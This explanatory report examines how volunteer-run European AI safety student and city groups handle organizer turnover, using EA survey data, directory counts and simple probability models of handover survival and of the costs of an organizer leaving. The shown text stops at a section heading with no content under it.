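# Organizer turnover and continuity in volunteer-run European AI safety groups

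## What are volunteer-run AI safety groups, and how do they operate in Europe?

AI safety is work to prevent advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from causing serious harm by accident, through misuse or because people lose control of it. It includes technical research into how AI systems behave, and governance work on the laws, standards and institutions that should constrain the companies building them.

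Volunteer-run AI safety groups are local clubs for people who want to learn about AI safety and perhaps work in it. Organizers plan a group's events and courses, recruit its members and handle its administration. A group is volunteer-run if its organizers are unpaid, even when a funder covers expenses such as food. In March 2026, *Communities*, the directory on the website AISafety.com, listed about forty local and national groups in Europe, from Bergen to Barcelona, including eight in Dutch university cities. The directory does not show which groups pay their organizers.

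Newcomers usually enter through an introductory course, which is closer to a seminar than to a lecture series. At the Oxford AI Safety Initiative, or OAISI, the early 2025 course put five to eight people in a room with a facilitator for two hours a week over six weeks. They did all the reading during the session. After three weeks on fundamentals they chose a technical or a governance track. Small groups can also join a shared course instead of building their own. ENAIS, Lili and Dennis (2025), in *AI Safety Collab 2026 Winter*, offered local organizers a curriculum for weekly groups of five to ten people, with a central team to handle applications and scheduling. (ENAIS is the European Network for AI Safety, a coordinator that links groups across the continent.)

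People who finish a course can move on to reading groups, research projects or hackathons, which are short events where teams build or test something. The AI Safety Initiative Groningen (AISIG) planned three discussion and research groups for 2024–25, according to AISIG's *Research & Discussion Groups*. One would cover interpretability (working out what happens inside an AI model), another governance and privacy, and the third the links between neuroscience and AI. Each would meet for about two hours every two weeks in cafes and offices around the city, guided by at least one expert or experienced student. AI Safety Amsterdam combines a course with hackathons, talks and a small research team of master's students. Groups also hold social events. Career advice is mostly informal; members of OAISI's committee, for instance, take bookings for one-to-one conversations.

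### University, city and national groups

Many AI safety groups grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, and they take the same forms as EA groups. According to *Types of groups*, a guide for EA organizers, university groups exist mainly to recruit students, city groups bring together people who live close enough to meet regularly, and national groups act as an umbrella for both.

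Students run most university groups, often through a small committee. Durham AI Safety's *About Us* page lists a lead organiser who also handles publicity, and co-organisers who double as treasurer and secretary. Student organisers do not have long in these roles. When Delta's *Humans of TU Delft* profiled Jan Wehner of the Delft AI Safety Initiative, for example, Wehner was already in the second year of a master's degree.

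City groups usually mix students with working people, and a less active one may just be a monthly meetup. National groups maintain a website, advise local organizers, translate materials and answer questions from the press. Countries with such a group include Germany, Hungary, Poland and Bulgaria. The same people sometimes run both a city group and a national one, and *Types of groups* warns that national duties can leave an organizer with less time for the local group. Some groups don't fit neatly into either category. Zurich AI Safety, for example, brings together students, researchers and professionals at the university ETH Zurich.

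A university group also has to decide whether to register as an official student club. Registered clubs usually get free rooms, a stall at the student fair and some money, but they have to do paperwork and follow university rules. AISIG's discussion groups had no affiliation with the University of Groningen, which helps explain why they met in cafes.

### An organizer's year

In *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, Lucy and Josh describe one academic year in unusual detail. They founded their group at the University of British Columbia in Vancouver during their final year as undergraduates. European student groups follow much the same calendar as this Canadian one.

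The year begins with recruitment. Most universities hold an autumn fair where new students look for clubs, and according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Tabling guide and club fairs*, organizers can reach far more students at once there than elsewhere. OAISI has held introductory talks in early October. Lucy and Josh held a launch event with a team of four and uncertain funding. More than 50 people came. Three of them offered to help, and two of those had joined the core team by the end of the year.

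Groups also run courses. The Vancouver group received 58 applications for its first introductory course and accepted 32 people. The organizers sorted them into four discussion groups by availability and technical background, and each group needed a facilitator, a room and dinner every week. Preparing for a separate policy reading group took its facilitators another two to four hours a week.

Interest fell after the winter break. The second course drew 26 applications, and only one participant from the first term wanted to facilitate in the second. Lucy and Josh had heard from other groups that such a drop is normal. The drop makes autumn recruitment more important, since a group that recruits badly in October has fewer people to choose from when it needs new leaders in spring. Lucy spent the second term on a full-time AI safety fellowship in London, and colleagues took over the work.

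Organizers look for successors in spring, as exams approach. Lucy and Josh found this hard even though they knew from the start that they would graduate. They advise organizers to sound out their most engaged members individually and to have everyone on the team write up their role before the academic year ends. OAISI invited applications for its 2025–26 general committee. Groups may run one more project in summer before the next fair, such as the two-week machine-learning bootcamp that OAISI scheduled for June and July 2025.

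Short degrees limit how long a student can lead a group. A master's student who joins in October and finishes the course by Christmas might help out in spring, lead the group the next year and then graduate. In *What university groups may be doing wrong in leadership succession*, Antonio likewise observed that by the time students in EA groups know enough to lead, they have little time left to do it.

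Over that year, one person accumulates much of the group's knowledge and access. This is especially true of founders, who usually start alone, as Chin and Rodskog (2026) observed of American groups in *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*. British student unions publish checklists of what a departing committee should pass on. UEA SU's *How to carry out a successful Committee Handover* covers email and social media passwords, access to group chats, room bookings that run past the old committee's term, and sponsor contacts. Imperial College Union's *Handover* adds budgets, risk assessments and the details of regular events.

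Those are the parts that fit in a document. Other things an organizer holds are closer to personal relationships:

- **Venues.** The Vancouver founders chose not to register their group and then struggled constantly to find rooms. Their advice to others in that position includes befriending professors, or finding students with special booking privileges. A successor does not inherit those friendships.
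- **Funders.** An organizer knows who reads the applications and what they will pay for. In Vancouver that was Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, and most of the money went on food. Funders change too: Covarrubias and Topaz (2025), in *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*, announced that Open Philanthropy was handing this funding over to Kairos, an organization that supports university AI safety groups.
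- **Members.** Some groups have a mailing list, but the directory entry for AI Safety Utrecht mentions a WhatsApp chat and no website. In a group like that, whoever administers the chat controls the only list of members.
- **Judgment.** An organizer learns which events flop and which members might one day lead. According to *Student groups should prioritize succession planning*, some of this experience is not worth trying to explain to a successor, although checklists can preserve the rest.

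*The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups*, written for AI safety organizers in early 2025, lists key information held by individual leaders as one warning sign of bad succession planning.

### Groups far from the jobs

AI safety jobs cluster in a few hubs, chiefly the San Francisco Bay Area and London. The research organization GovAI was still in Oxford in early 2025, but it told applicants in its *Research Management Associate/Research Manager (Fellowship)* advertisement to expect a move to London. Pay is also higher in the hubs. When Kairos advertised senior roles in 2026, base salaries reached $195,000 in general and $270,000 in the Bay Area. Kairos also promised higher pay in other hubs, such as London, Washington, Boston and New York, but named none in continental Europe.

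Supporters of building groups in places like Groningen and Bergen argue that capable people live in many places, and that most of them will never hear of AI safety unless someone near them introduces it. This is the case for field-building, which means bringing people into AI safety and helping them start careers there. Chin and Rodskog cite a 2023 survey of people working on catastrophic risks, in which university groups were the most common influence on respondents' careers. Such a survey reaches only people who ended up in the field, so it cannot show how many students passed through a group and went on to do something else.

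Lucy and Josh tried to measure the group's effect on its members. In an anonymous survey, they asked participants how strongly they agreed that they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. Twenty-two people answered at the first session and sixteen at the last, and the answers barely changed. The founders also knew of about seven former participants who now work in AI safety, and guessed that the group had influenced some of those choices. Both findings could be true, because a group may greatly affect a few members while having little effect on the average one.

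Those few will usually have to move. A group in a city with no AI safety employers can offer them a course, friends and a reference, but not a job, so it tends to lose its most successful members. Nearby employers alone do not solve the problem. Brussels has several think tanks working on AI policy, but when Gergő called for founders in *Help us seed AI Safety Brussels*, the city had no established AI safety group with paid staff. Volunteers ran the existing meetups, and senior people in the field were too busy with their own work to teach newcomers.

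### The overlap with effective altruism groups

There appears to be no census of how long AI safety groups survive. Most of the available numbers come from EA groups, which are older and have been studied more closely. It is unclear how well those numbers apply to AI safety groups.

AI safety groups have a fair amount in common with effective altruism (EA) groups, including people and structures. In Switzerland, the AI safety group for Lausanne's two universities operates under EA Lausanne. The EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, lists the Delft AI Safety Initiative in its directory of groups. Gergő founded both the EA and the AI safety organizations in Hungary. James Lester, listed as president on OAISI's committee page, first became concerned about extreme AI risks through the EA community. The Vancouver founders looked for teammates at their university's EA club. Most importantly,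 students who run either kind of group face the same exams and graduation dates.

Unlike EA groups, which cover many causes, AI safety groups ask for a specific interest and often some technical skill, which narrows the pool of possible successors. That pool may now be growing quickly, though. Kairos reported that applications to its research training program, SPAR, rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months of 2026, so figures from earlier years may understate how easily an AI safety group can recruit today.

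EA groups and AI safety groups also compete for organizers. Antonio, who interviewed EA organizers and their mentors, found that promising successors sometimes left to start or join an AI safety group. If an EA group collapsed for this reason, the EA statistics would count it as a failure, even though an AI safety group had gained an organizer. Antonio described these findings as anecdotal and had moderate confidence in them. They show that such transfers happen, but not how often.

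### Succession, handover and the end of a group

Antonio also distinguished between succession and handover, a distinction useful for both kinds of group. Succession means finding and choosing the next organizer. Handover comes afterwards, when the outgoing organizer passes on knowledge, contacts, accounts and duties. A group can find a willing successor but fail at the handover, for example if the new organizer cannot open the group's documents.

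A dormant group still exists in name but has stopped running activities. A continuity failure occurs when a group closes, goes dormant or loses most of its activity because its organizers left. According to *10 mistakes I made during our uni group succession*, an organizer's account of leaving a vegan student group, university groups often die when a leader leaves without a qualified successor. This is an experienced organizer's impression, not a finding based on a count of groups. Organizers also sometimes leave a group that is already failing, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the departure caused the failure.

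Even when a group has ended, it is hard to establish the date. Volunteer groups seldom have reason to announce that they have closed, and their websites can stay online for years. Student groups also go quiet every summer, so outsiders may not be able to tell a closed group from one on break. This is a particular problem in Europe, where ENAIS's founders cited the lack of interaction among groups as a reason for starting the network. Robertson acknowledged in *Bryce Robertson's Shortform* that lists of local groups generally go out of date, and described a schedule of regular checks to keep AISafety.com's own lists current. In March 2026, that site's directory marked the groups in Munich and Würzburg as inactive but did not indicate when either had stopped.

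Registered clubs may have records of whether they plan to continue, which unregistered groups lack. Durham SU's *How To Successfully Handover to Your New Exec Team* instructs committees to complete a form confirming that their group will continue next year, so a missing form is at least a dated sign of trouble. A team can also appear to have disbanded when it has continued under a new name. According to OAISI's *About Us*, the team behind OxAI Safety and Governance left to form OAISI in summer 2024, so anyone tracking the old name would have recorded a closure.

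A volunteer-run group can have several plausible end dates. For example, an organizer might hold a last reading group in May, graduate in July and never find a successor. Nobody books a stall at the October fair, and a directory editor marks the group inactive the following March. The group's recorded lifespan can differ by up to ten months depending on which of these dates is used.

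## How likely is a group to survive a change of organizers?

Most of the evidence from EA groups is organizers' guesses about whether their groups will survive. Two counts of those groups also allow a rough estimate of how many actually closed, which suggests that the groups may be more likely to survive than their organizers expect.

### What organizers expect

Moss, in *Local EA group organizers survey 2019*, reported answers from 176 EA groups in more than 40 countries, half of them in Europe. Asked how likely their group was to keep functioning after its current organizers left, about 58% of organizers put the chance above 50%. About 15% were 91–100% certain that their group would continue, and about 12% thought it almost certain to end. Moss gave no separate figures for Europe on this question.

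The survey also asked why a group might not continue. The most common reason was that organizers had failed to find anyone motivated or suitable to replace them. Moss distinguished this from being too busy to look, and took it as a sign that the pool of candidates was weak. The next most common reason was that the group was too small. The median group had ten regular attendees, and in some groups the organizers were the only members. Larger groups worried that all their leaders would leave at once, usually because they would graduate together. These reasons overlapped. Better handover documents would not fix the first two, because both are shortages of people.

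Organizers of larger groups tended to be more confident that their group would survive a change of organizers, as did the few who organized full-time. A capable organizer might both attract members and find a successor, so this doesn't show that growing a group makes it last.

### Why were city groups less confident?

The median university group put its chance of continuing at 61–70%, compared with 41–50% for the median city group, even though university groups lose their leaders on a fixed schedule.

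Moss offered two explanations. University organizers may be more optimistic, which the survey could not check because it did not measure actual closures. Or university groups may really be stronger. They engaged more people on average and had more regular attendees, though fewer members who were deeply involved in EA. None of these differences was statistically significant.

The groups' ages give some support to the first explanation. The median group was three years old, and 43% had started within the previous two years, so many student organizers had probably never seen their group go through a handover. New student organizers do seem confident. *Retrospective* (Joris, McCurdy and colleagues, 2023) reviewed a support program for 63 mostly new university EA groups. Of the 54 organizers who answered, 51 said they would run another introductory course at their university, and the other three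 said "maybe". They were reporting their intentions to the program's own staff, and the review came out about two months after the program ended, too early to check whether they followed through.

Student and city organizers may also have been imagining different kinds of departure. A student knows roughly when they will graduate and may already have a successor in mind, while a city organizer with a local job may have been imagining a sudden departure at an unknown date.

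Moss's evidence on students is also inconsistent. In the analysis of stability, groups with a higher share of students rated themselves more likely to continue, a statistically significant result. Earlier in the same report, however, Moss writes that the share of students does not appear to correlate with the likelihood of continuing. The gap between city and university groups does not depend on that analysis, but it has less support than it first seems to.

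### Earlier and later surveys

The Local Effective Altruism Network (LEAN) asked a very similar question in a 2017 survey of 98 EA organizers. It concluded that groups were somewhat vulnerable and depended on particular people. Two years later, Moss likewise judged most groups to be new, small and fragile.

The later surveys covered more groups but did not report on this question. *EA groups survey 2020*, which came from Rethink Priorities like the 2019 survey, drew responses from 222 groups, about 95% of those known. A December 2022 census by the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), reported in *Growth and engagement in EA groups*, reached 309 active groups. The latest answers in this series are therefore from 2019, before the pandemic.

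These figures also measure organizers' beliefs rather than survival rates. If 60% of organizers expect their groups to continue, the share that actually do could be higher or lower. One could test the organizers' judgment by sorting the 2019 groups by their organizers' confidence and checking which still existed in 2022. Neither of the later surveys reported such a test.

### The missing groups

Surveys of this kind are also subject to survivorship bias because they reach only groups that still have someone to answer. Suppose 100 groups start in the same year and 40 close within three years. A survey in the fourth year can reach at most the 60 that remain. If their organizers are confident, a new founder can infer little from that about the original 100.

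Of the active groups that responded to the 2022 census, 281 gave a founding date, and 196 of those had existed a year earlier. Comparing these figures gives growth of 43% in one year, which is too high because the 196 leaves out any group that was active in 2021 and closed before the census.

CEA had a better baseline in its own records, which contained 233 known active groups in late 2020 and 362 in January 2023. That is growth of 55% over two years. To divide it between the years, CEA assumed that growth in 2022 was 1.65 times growth in 2021, as in the uncorrected figures (43% against 26%). If *x* is growth in 2022, then:

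(1 + *x*/1.65) × (1 + *x*) = 1.55

This gives about 31% for 2022 and 19% for 2021. Counting only the survivors had inflated growth in 2022 by about 12 percentage points.

CEA did not publish a closure rate, but the same numbers allow a rough estimate. The 26% figure implies that about 156 of the 281 groups with known start dates, or 55%, already existed at the end of 2020. If all 362 known groups had the same mix of ages, about 200 of them dated from 2020 or earlier. CEA knew of 233 active groups at the end of 2020, so about 33 of them, or 14%, had stopped within two years.

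This estimate could easily be wrong. It assumes that groups without a recorded founding date were no older or younger than the rest, and that CEA's list was equally complete both times. If the list missed more groups in 2020 than in 2023, the true loss was larger. The estimate also leaves out groups that both started and closed between the two counts. Conditions were unusually good, because EA groups had more funding than before for most of the period. The 14% includes closures from any cause, not only failures of continuity.

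Asking groups directly would have produced a much lower figure, because a group that has lost all its organizers usually has nobody left to fill in the form. Only 28 of the 337 groups that completed the census called themselves inactive. Half of those had not yet started, and the other 14 had stopped.

### Has anyone counted closed AI safety groups?

There appears to be no count of how many AI safety groups survive a change of organizers. The organizations that support these groups mostly publish figures on growth. Kairos reported that its Pathfinder program for university groups had grown from 15 organizers per semester to over 100, and Chin and Rodskog found groups at 37 of the top 100 American universities. Neither reported how many groups had closed. *What Has the CEA Uni Groups Team Been up To?* (CEA Groups Team, 2024) described incomplete handover as a common problem for university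 EA groups, but also gave no number of closures.

The nearest substitute is AISafety.com's directory, *In-person AI safety communities*, which gives each group an activity level. In March 2026, it marked five European groups focused mainly on AI safety as inactive: the groups in Munich and Würzburg, AI Safety Uppsala, Safe AI London and the Oxford AI Safety Reading Group. Those five are roughly one in eight of the European groups in the directory. Two more inactive groups, in Cambridge and Rotterdam, focused partly on AI safety. Only the Uppsala entry gives a reason, which is that the original organizer no longer had time.

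The one-in-eight figure is not a survival rate, because the directory does not show how long each group lasted and can't include groups that disappeared before anyone listed them. Closures may also appear in the directory late. Robertson planned to check the full list every three months and was only considering asking organizers for updates every six months.

A city may still have an AI safety group after one closes. The directory rated another group very active in each of Oxford, Cambridge and London, but listed no other group in Munich, Würzburg, Uppsala or Rotterdam. A closure in one of those last four cities probably harms local newcomers more than a closure in London does.

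### How repeated handovers add up

A group that lasts for many years has to change organizers many times. Let *p* be the probability that a group gets through one such change, including both finding a successor and handing over to them. If *p* stays the same and each change is independent of the last, the probability of surviving *n* changes is *p*^*n*. With illustrative values of *p*, this gives:

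| Chance of surviving each handover | After one | After three | After five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 22% | 8% |
| 75% | 75% | 42% | 24% |
| 90% | 90% | 73% | 59% |

If a group has probability *p* of surviving each handover, raising *p* from 0.6 to 0.9 makes it 1.5 times as likely to survive the next handover and about 3.4 times as likely to survive the next three.

A group's survival also depends on how often it changes organizers. Suppose the median answers from 2019 were accurate, with *p* at about 0.65 for university groups and 0.45 for city groups. A university group that changes leaders every year would have an 18% chance of lasting four years, while a city group that changes leaders once in that time would have a 45% chance. If the student leaders served two years each, the university group's chance would rise to 42%, close to the city group's. Student organizers could therefore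 be right to feel more confident about the next handover even if their groups are less likely to last four years.

The closure estimate from the census suggests a higher *p* than most organizers expected. If every group changed organizers once in those two years, and closed only for that reason, losing 14% of groups means that *p* was about 0.86. If every group changed organizers twice, *p* was about 0.93. The typical organizer in 2019 expected a *p* of a little over one half, which would fit the closure estimate only if fewer than about a third of the groups changed organizers at all. That seems unlikely for a movement with so many student leaders. Organizers may have been too pessimistic, though CEA's list may still have contained dormant groups.

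The model's weakest assumption is that all groups are alike. If half instead have a 90% chance of surviving each handover and half have a 30% chance, the average is still 60%, but 38% of the groups survive three handovers instead of 22%, because the weak groups close early. About 96% of the survivors are strong groups. Their organizers would have good reason to be confident, but the founder of a new group could not assume the same odds.

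### Does it help to have three organizers?

A larger team protects a group only if its members leave at different times. If three organizers each have a 50% chance of leaving in a given year, and they leave independently, the chance of losing all three that year is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, compared with 50% for a group with a single organizer.

Suppose the three organizers are classmates on a two-year master's program. Each still leaves in one year out of two on average, but they all graduate in the same summer, so the group loses its whole leadership every second year, just as it would with one organizer. The larger groups described this problem in the 2019 survey. City groups that mix students with working people should suffer less from it, which makes their low confidence in that survey harder to explain.

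A group is more likely to survive if it chooses organizers from different years than if it chooses them at random. If one is in the first year of a master's program and another is in the second, only one of them graduates each summer. The other can keep the group running and train a newcomer in the autumn.

Even a team whose members leave independently needs new recruits. If nobody joins the three organizers in the first example, the chance that all of them have left is 42% after two years and 67% after three. Having more organizers gives the group more time to find successors.

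A group may have several organizers and still rely on one of them for much of its work. In the 2020 survey of EA groups, the median organizer spent 10 hours a month on the group, while the median estimate for all of a group's organizers combined was 20. These separate medians don't describe any one group, but they suggest that one person often did about half the work. If that person runs the introductory course and leaves when nobody else can take it over, a group with three organizers may lose most of its activity even though the other two stay.

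## Why do organizers leave, and is their leaving always a loss?

A group's chance of replacing an organizer depends partly on why that organizer left. A whole team may graduate at once, but everyone will have known the date for a year. Job offers usually draw away one organizer at a time, sometimes within weeks. Nobody appears to have counted how often AI safety organizers leave for each reason, so the evidence consists of individual accounts and a few surveys of related groups.

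### Graduation and exchange semesters

Groups get more warning of departures caused by graduation than of any others, even when several leaders graduate at once. Lucy and Josh, who founded the Vancouver group, left together for direct work in AI safety. They had struggled to find successors even though their leadership team had grown to twelve people.

One student's graduation can also affect several groups. Alexander Müller directs Safe AI Netherlands, a national organization with chapters in Groningen, Utrecht and Amsterdam, while studying for a master's degree in Groningen. All three chapters depend on his plans for now, though he might well stay on after graduating.

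An organizer who leaves for an exchange semester usually goes alone, gives a few months' notice, and comes back. In a two-year master's program, though, they may return with only a semester or two left. No European AI safety group seems to have published an account of such an absence. The closest case is from Vancouver, where the team gave each program its own lead while Lucy, one of the group's two founders, spent a term on a fellowship in London. Most of the leads needed little oversight. This gave the group practice working without one founder before both left.

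### Moving for work

City groups are more likely to lose organizers who move for a job or a doctorate. Usually one person leaves, and the group can prepare between the accepted offer and the start date, often a few months. *Retention in EA* (West, 2021) summarizes interviews with about 20 people, mostly organizers of non-university groups, on why people leave EA. Seven of them mentioned a major life event, such as moving or having a child, after which someone stepped back and never rejoined. One suggestion was to favor older organizers who won't change cities. The interviewees were describing people who left EA entirely, so the figures are only a rough guide to why people stop organizing.

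Many of these moves lead out of continental Europe. Kiorri (2026) reported in *The AI brain drain* that many of Europe's best AI researchers, engineers and founders leave, mostly for the US, Britain or the Gulf. Even London is now much harder for other Europeans to work in, according to *A Distributed Approach to European AI Safety Coordination* (2025), a plan to build a network from Zurich. In *Dutch AI Safety Coordination Forum*, HenningB and Herbert (2023) counted 162 people who had completed an introductory course in five Dutch cities, and listed a lack of AI safety jobs among the groups' main obstacles.

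Organizations in the hubs can recruit an organizer quickly. The Generator Residency, for example, is a three-month program in Berkeley for people who want to run AI safety projects and organizations rather than do research. Its hosts, Kairos and the research center Constellation, closed applications on April 27, 2026 and planned to start the program on June 15. An organizer who applied on the last day would have had seven weeks to get a place, find a successor and move, during exam season at many universities. Some residents could stay another three months, which would keep them away during autumn recruitment.

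### Exhaustion

An exhausted organizer may cancel a reading group, answer messages more slowly and then stop answering, and colleagues may not recognize the pattern until afterwards. Exhaustion usually affects one person first, but the others then have more work and may become exhausted too.

*What happens after we bring people into AI safety* (2026), by a Generator resident who had previously organized a university group, describes people who treated their AI safety group as a full-time job and did the bare minimum to stay enrolled. It also cites a survey of about 80 people working on AI safety, animal welfare and other causes, in which 59% reported burnout and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Respondents chose to take part, and people with burnout may have been more willing to answer. The survey also covered people in these fields generally, whereas most volunteer organizers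 are studying or working another job as well, but can quit organizing without losing an income.

Five of West's interviewees named burnout or mental health as a reason people left EA. Pay doesn't remove the strain, and paid organizers also worry about their next grant. In a comment on *Things EA group organisers need to hear*, a full-time community builder said they often wondered why they gave so much.

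### The higher status of research

Some organizers leave because they would rather do research, and many potential successors feel the same way, so even one departure can become a problem for the whole team. A former Oxford organizer recalled in *Mistakes I made running an AI safety student group* that the members all found research "cooler and higher-status" than community building.

The job market reinforces that preference. Kairos and Constellation estimated in April 2026 that about 20 research fellowships would train 2,000–2,500 people that year. The few programs that prepare people for field-building led to only 5–10 hires a year. Even among Pathfinder's university organizers, the vast majority intended to become researchers. Someone who enjoys running a group has no obvious next job, while a researcher can move through a series of courses and fellowships. *AI safety undervalues founders*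 (2025) argues that training programs also have lower status than the research organizations they helped build.

A group can predict this years ahead by asking its members what they want to do. But it may have caused the problem by recruiting only people who want to do research. New field-building careers might help, although the Generator Residency shows that they can also draw organizers to a hub.

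### Where European organizers have gone

Several European organizers have published enough about themselves to trace their moves:

- **Oxford.** Nick Marsh, a co-founder of OAISI, took leave from an undergraduate degree to work with the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the development of AI. Marsh remained an adviser to the group. James Lester, also of OAISI, spent the summer of 2026 at the Generator Residency working on support for university groups.
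- **Saarland.** Manon Kempermann founded AI Safety Saarland and became technical program lead of a national organization, according to Manifund's *Safe AI Germany (SAIGE)*. In *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* (2026), Kempermann and a colleague described their work at the Generator Residency on a course in Washington for technical people considering AI policy.
- **Delft.** Patrik Bartak helped coordinate the Delft group and now focuses on technical research, while advising AI Safety Amsterdam.
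- **Eindhoven and Tilburg.** Jelle Donders founded EA and AI safety groups in both cities, then took a master's degree and turned towards AI governance. Donders is now working to establish a Dutch AI Security Institute, according to Foresight Institute's *Jelle Donders*.

Groups don't always lose an organizer's knowledge when that person leaves. Marsh and Bartak kept advising groups, and Lester's new work was meant to help them. Organizers can also take a job without leaving. Rohan Selva-Radov worked on AI safety investments while president of OAISI and a second-year undergraduate. But these cases are a biased sample, because people write profiles when they have a new job to describe, and those who stopped because they were tired or lost interest rarely do.

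### Is departure what the group is for?

If a group exists to start careers in AI safety, an organizer who gets a job in AI safety is one of its successes. The founders of an earlier Oxford group wrote in *Establishing Oxford's AI safety student group* that they wanted more and better technical people to pursue AI safety research careers. They have since changed their objectives, but other organizations still encourage organizers to take such jobs. When Kairos (2026) advertised a job supporting university groups, the duties included helping top organizers move into full-time AI safety work.

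*The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* argues that the most impactful careers to come out of these groups have often been the organizers' own, and advises organizers not to give up full-time research to do more organizing. It suggests that those who aren't yet doing useful research ask whether they could be within two or three years and, if so, use the group to get there. One commenter regretted much of the time they spent starting a club at college, because they thought their direct work had since done far more good.

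The claim about organizers' careers is plausible, but the post gives no data for it. Organizers are usually the members who cared most from the start, and many might have found jobs in AI safety without running a group. Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative, a large student group in Atlanta, reported that almost all its members who completed competitive fellowships or seemed likely to stay in the field had shown interest early on. If that is typical, organizers' successful careers show that groups attract promising people, but not how much the groups helped them.

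Some funders would give the opposite career advice. Asya, who works on field-building grants at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), argued in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) that someone who persuades an equally talented friend to spend a career on AI safety may do almost twice as much good as by working alone. Asya also thought that many recent hires in AI safety research and policy would do more good by helping to found or lead a field-building organization. In the 2023 survey that Chin and Rodskog cited, 82 of 329 respondents (25%) named a university group among the four main influences on their careers.

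Asya's team funds university groups and ran the survey partly to evaluate its own grants, so it has a stake in the results. The advice is also about paid leadership roles at top organizations, so it doesn't follow that a researcher should turn down a job to spend another year running a volunteer group.

### What happens when nobody takes over

The main objection to celebrating every departure is that the group may close and stop bringing people into the field. The strategy post accepts this objection and recommends that organizers plan their succession even if they expect advanced AI soon, because new students arrive every year and AI may take longer than expected. Finding a successor while a group is running is also much easier than reviving the group later.

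The University of Pennsylvania's AI safety group supports the last point. It was active until late 2024. In *Help (re)start AI Safety at UPenn!*, Hazem and galchen2 (August 2026) announced that two second-year students were restarting it. The students were still trying to regain access to the old group's email, Slack and data. Penn had an active EA group and an AI safety research center, and an outside organization had encouraged the students to begin. Even with that help, the university went more than a year and a half without an active AI safety group.

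A smaller European city may have none of these advantages. Chin and Rodskog's AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which looks for people to start university groups, observes that a group usually forms only when a rare student steps forward. That student has to become "the AI safety person" on campus, and the students best suited to the job are often busy. In a hub, researchers and former organizers might do the job instead. The Dutch groups that met in 2023 couldn't spare people for joint working groups, so they probably had little capacity to revive a neighboring group.

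A group with enough people can lose organizers and still keep running. An organizer in Georgia Tech's group, Parv, left for a fellowship and became chief of staff at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. In the 2025–26 academic year, the group placed more than 15 members in paid fellowships and full-time roles. It has 50–100 active members and pairs each new organizer with an experienced one, which most European groups would struggle to match.

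### When does leaving do more good than harm?

Suppose an organizer can take an AI safety job now or stay for another year. Leaving now is a net gain if:

*V* > *F* × (*p*₁ − *p*₂)

Here *V* is the value of the organizer's earlier start and *F* is the value of what the group would produce if it survived. The group survives with probability *p*₁ if the organizer stays and *p*₂ if the organizer leaves. The comparison doesn't apply to organizers who have to leave anyway, since they can only decide how well to prepare.

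The numbers in this example are invented. One unit is a year of full-time AI safety work by one person, so starting a year earlier gives *V* = 1. Suppose the group recruits one person every two years, starting two years from now, and none of them would otherwise have entered the field. Each works until human work on AI safety stops mattering, either because AI systems do it or because the outcome is settled. If that happens in ten years, the recruits contribute 8 + 6 + 4 + 2 = 20 years of work.

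Suppose also that the group has an 80% chance of surviving if the organizer stays, 50% if they leave without a successor, and 76% if a trained successor takes over.

| Years in which human work matters | Group's future value (*F*) | Expected loss without a successor | Expected loss with a trained successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.2 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 20 | 6 | 0.8 |

Leaving is worthwhile when the loss is below 1. With a trained successor, it is worthwhile in all three cases. Without one, it does more good than harm over three years, slightly more harm than good over five, and far more harm than good over ten. On these numbers, an organizer can follow both parts of the strategy post's advice by finding a successor and then taking the research job.

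Distance from a hub matters most in the middle case. If someone would restart a closed group after two years, closure causes a loss of 3 units over five years instead of 4. This reduces the expected loss without a successor from 1.2 to 0.9, making leaving slightly better than staying. If nobody would restart the group, staying is still better.

The value of the earlier start is just as uncertain. If the next-best candidate would have done the job 80% as well, the organizer adds only 0.2 units by taking it, and leaving without a successor is a mistake even over three years. Kairos and Constellation found that research jobs often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other roles may attract five or fewer. An organizer who takes a hard-to-fill operations job may therefore add more than one who takes a popular research job. An exceptional researcher could be worth several units, which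 would favor leaving.

### How short timelines affect investment in groups

In AI safety, people with short timelines expect AI to be able to do most human work within a few years. As the table shows, they might invest less in groups because a group takes time to produce anything, while an organizer who starts work today contributes immediately.

Few people are certain about their timelines, however. The strategy post quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a well-known forecaster, who in early 2025 gave a 50% chance that AI could automate 99% of fully remote jobs by the end of 2027. About a quarter of his probability fell after 2035. Suppose an organizer thinks human work is equally likely to matter for three years or for ten. Leaving without a successor then loses an average of (0.3 + 6) ÷ 2, or about 3.2 units, and gains 1. To break even, the organizer would have to be about 88% sure of the three-year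 case. Someone could still defend leaving at even odds by arguing that a year of work matters more if little time remains, but it would have to matter about seven times as much.

Yixiong and Parv (2025) wrote in *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* that Georgia Tech's group would spend less time training new undergraduates, partly because of AI timelines. An organizer at the University of Chicago replied that a first-year student probably needs at least three years to reach a good research organization, and that university groups can achieve much more if advanced AI is at least five years away. The organizer also noted that the Chicago students most serious about short timelines tended to drop out, and that three had done so.

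Kairos came to the opposite conclusion about investment. It once estimated that its most promising participants needed one to three years to start having an impact, so it considered redirecting much of its work. By 2026 it had cut the estimate to five to nine months, and it decided to put more into university groups. In the example above, if the first recruit starts after one year instead of two, the group's future value over three years doubles from 1 to 2.

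Kairos's estimate covers only the most promising participants, roughly the top 30% in Pathfinder. It may also be too low, because a new program's early results mostly capture people who move quickly, while slower ones from the same intake are still studying. The Chicago organizer was describing beginners, so both estimates could be right.

Kairos attributes the change mainly to a stronger sense of urgency, which has led more people to drop out of university for direct work. That helps explain why Kairos sees faster results from groups, but it also makes their leadership less predictable. A group can start looking for a successor in spring if its president is due to graduate in July, but may have only weeks to find one if the president drops out in November.

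## Why do handovers fail, and what do handover guides recommend?

Organizers can hand over badly even when they know a year ahead when they will leave. In 2024, organizers from 13 AI safety university groups pooled their opinions in *AI Safety University Organizing*. They were confident that succession planning was a significant challenge, but the document gives it only one line and no advice. Nearly all the detailed advice comes from EA groups and other student societies, so it applies to AI safety groups only to the extent that their circumstances are similar.

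### What the CEA study found

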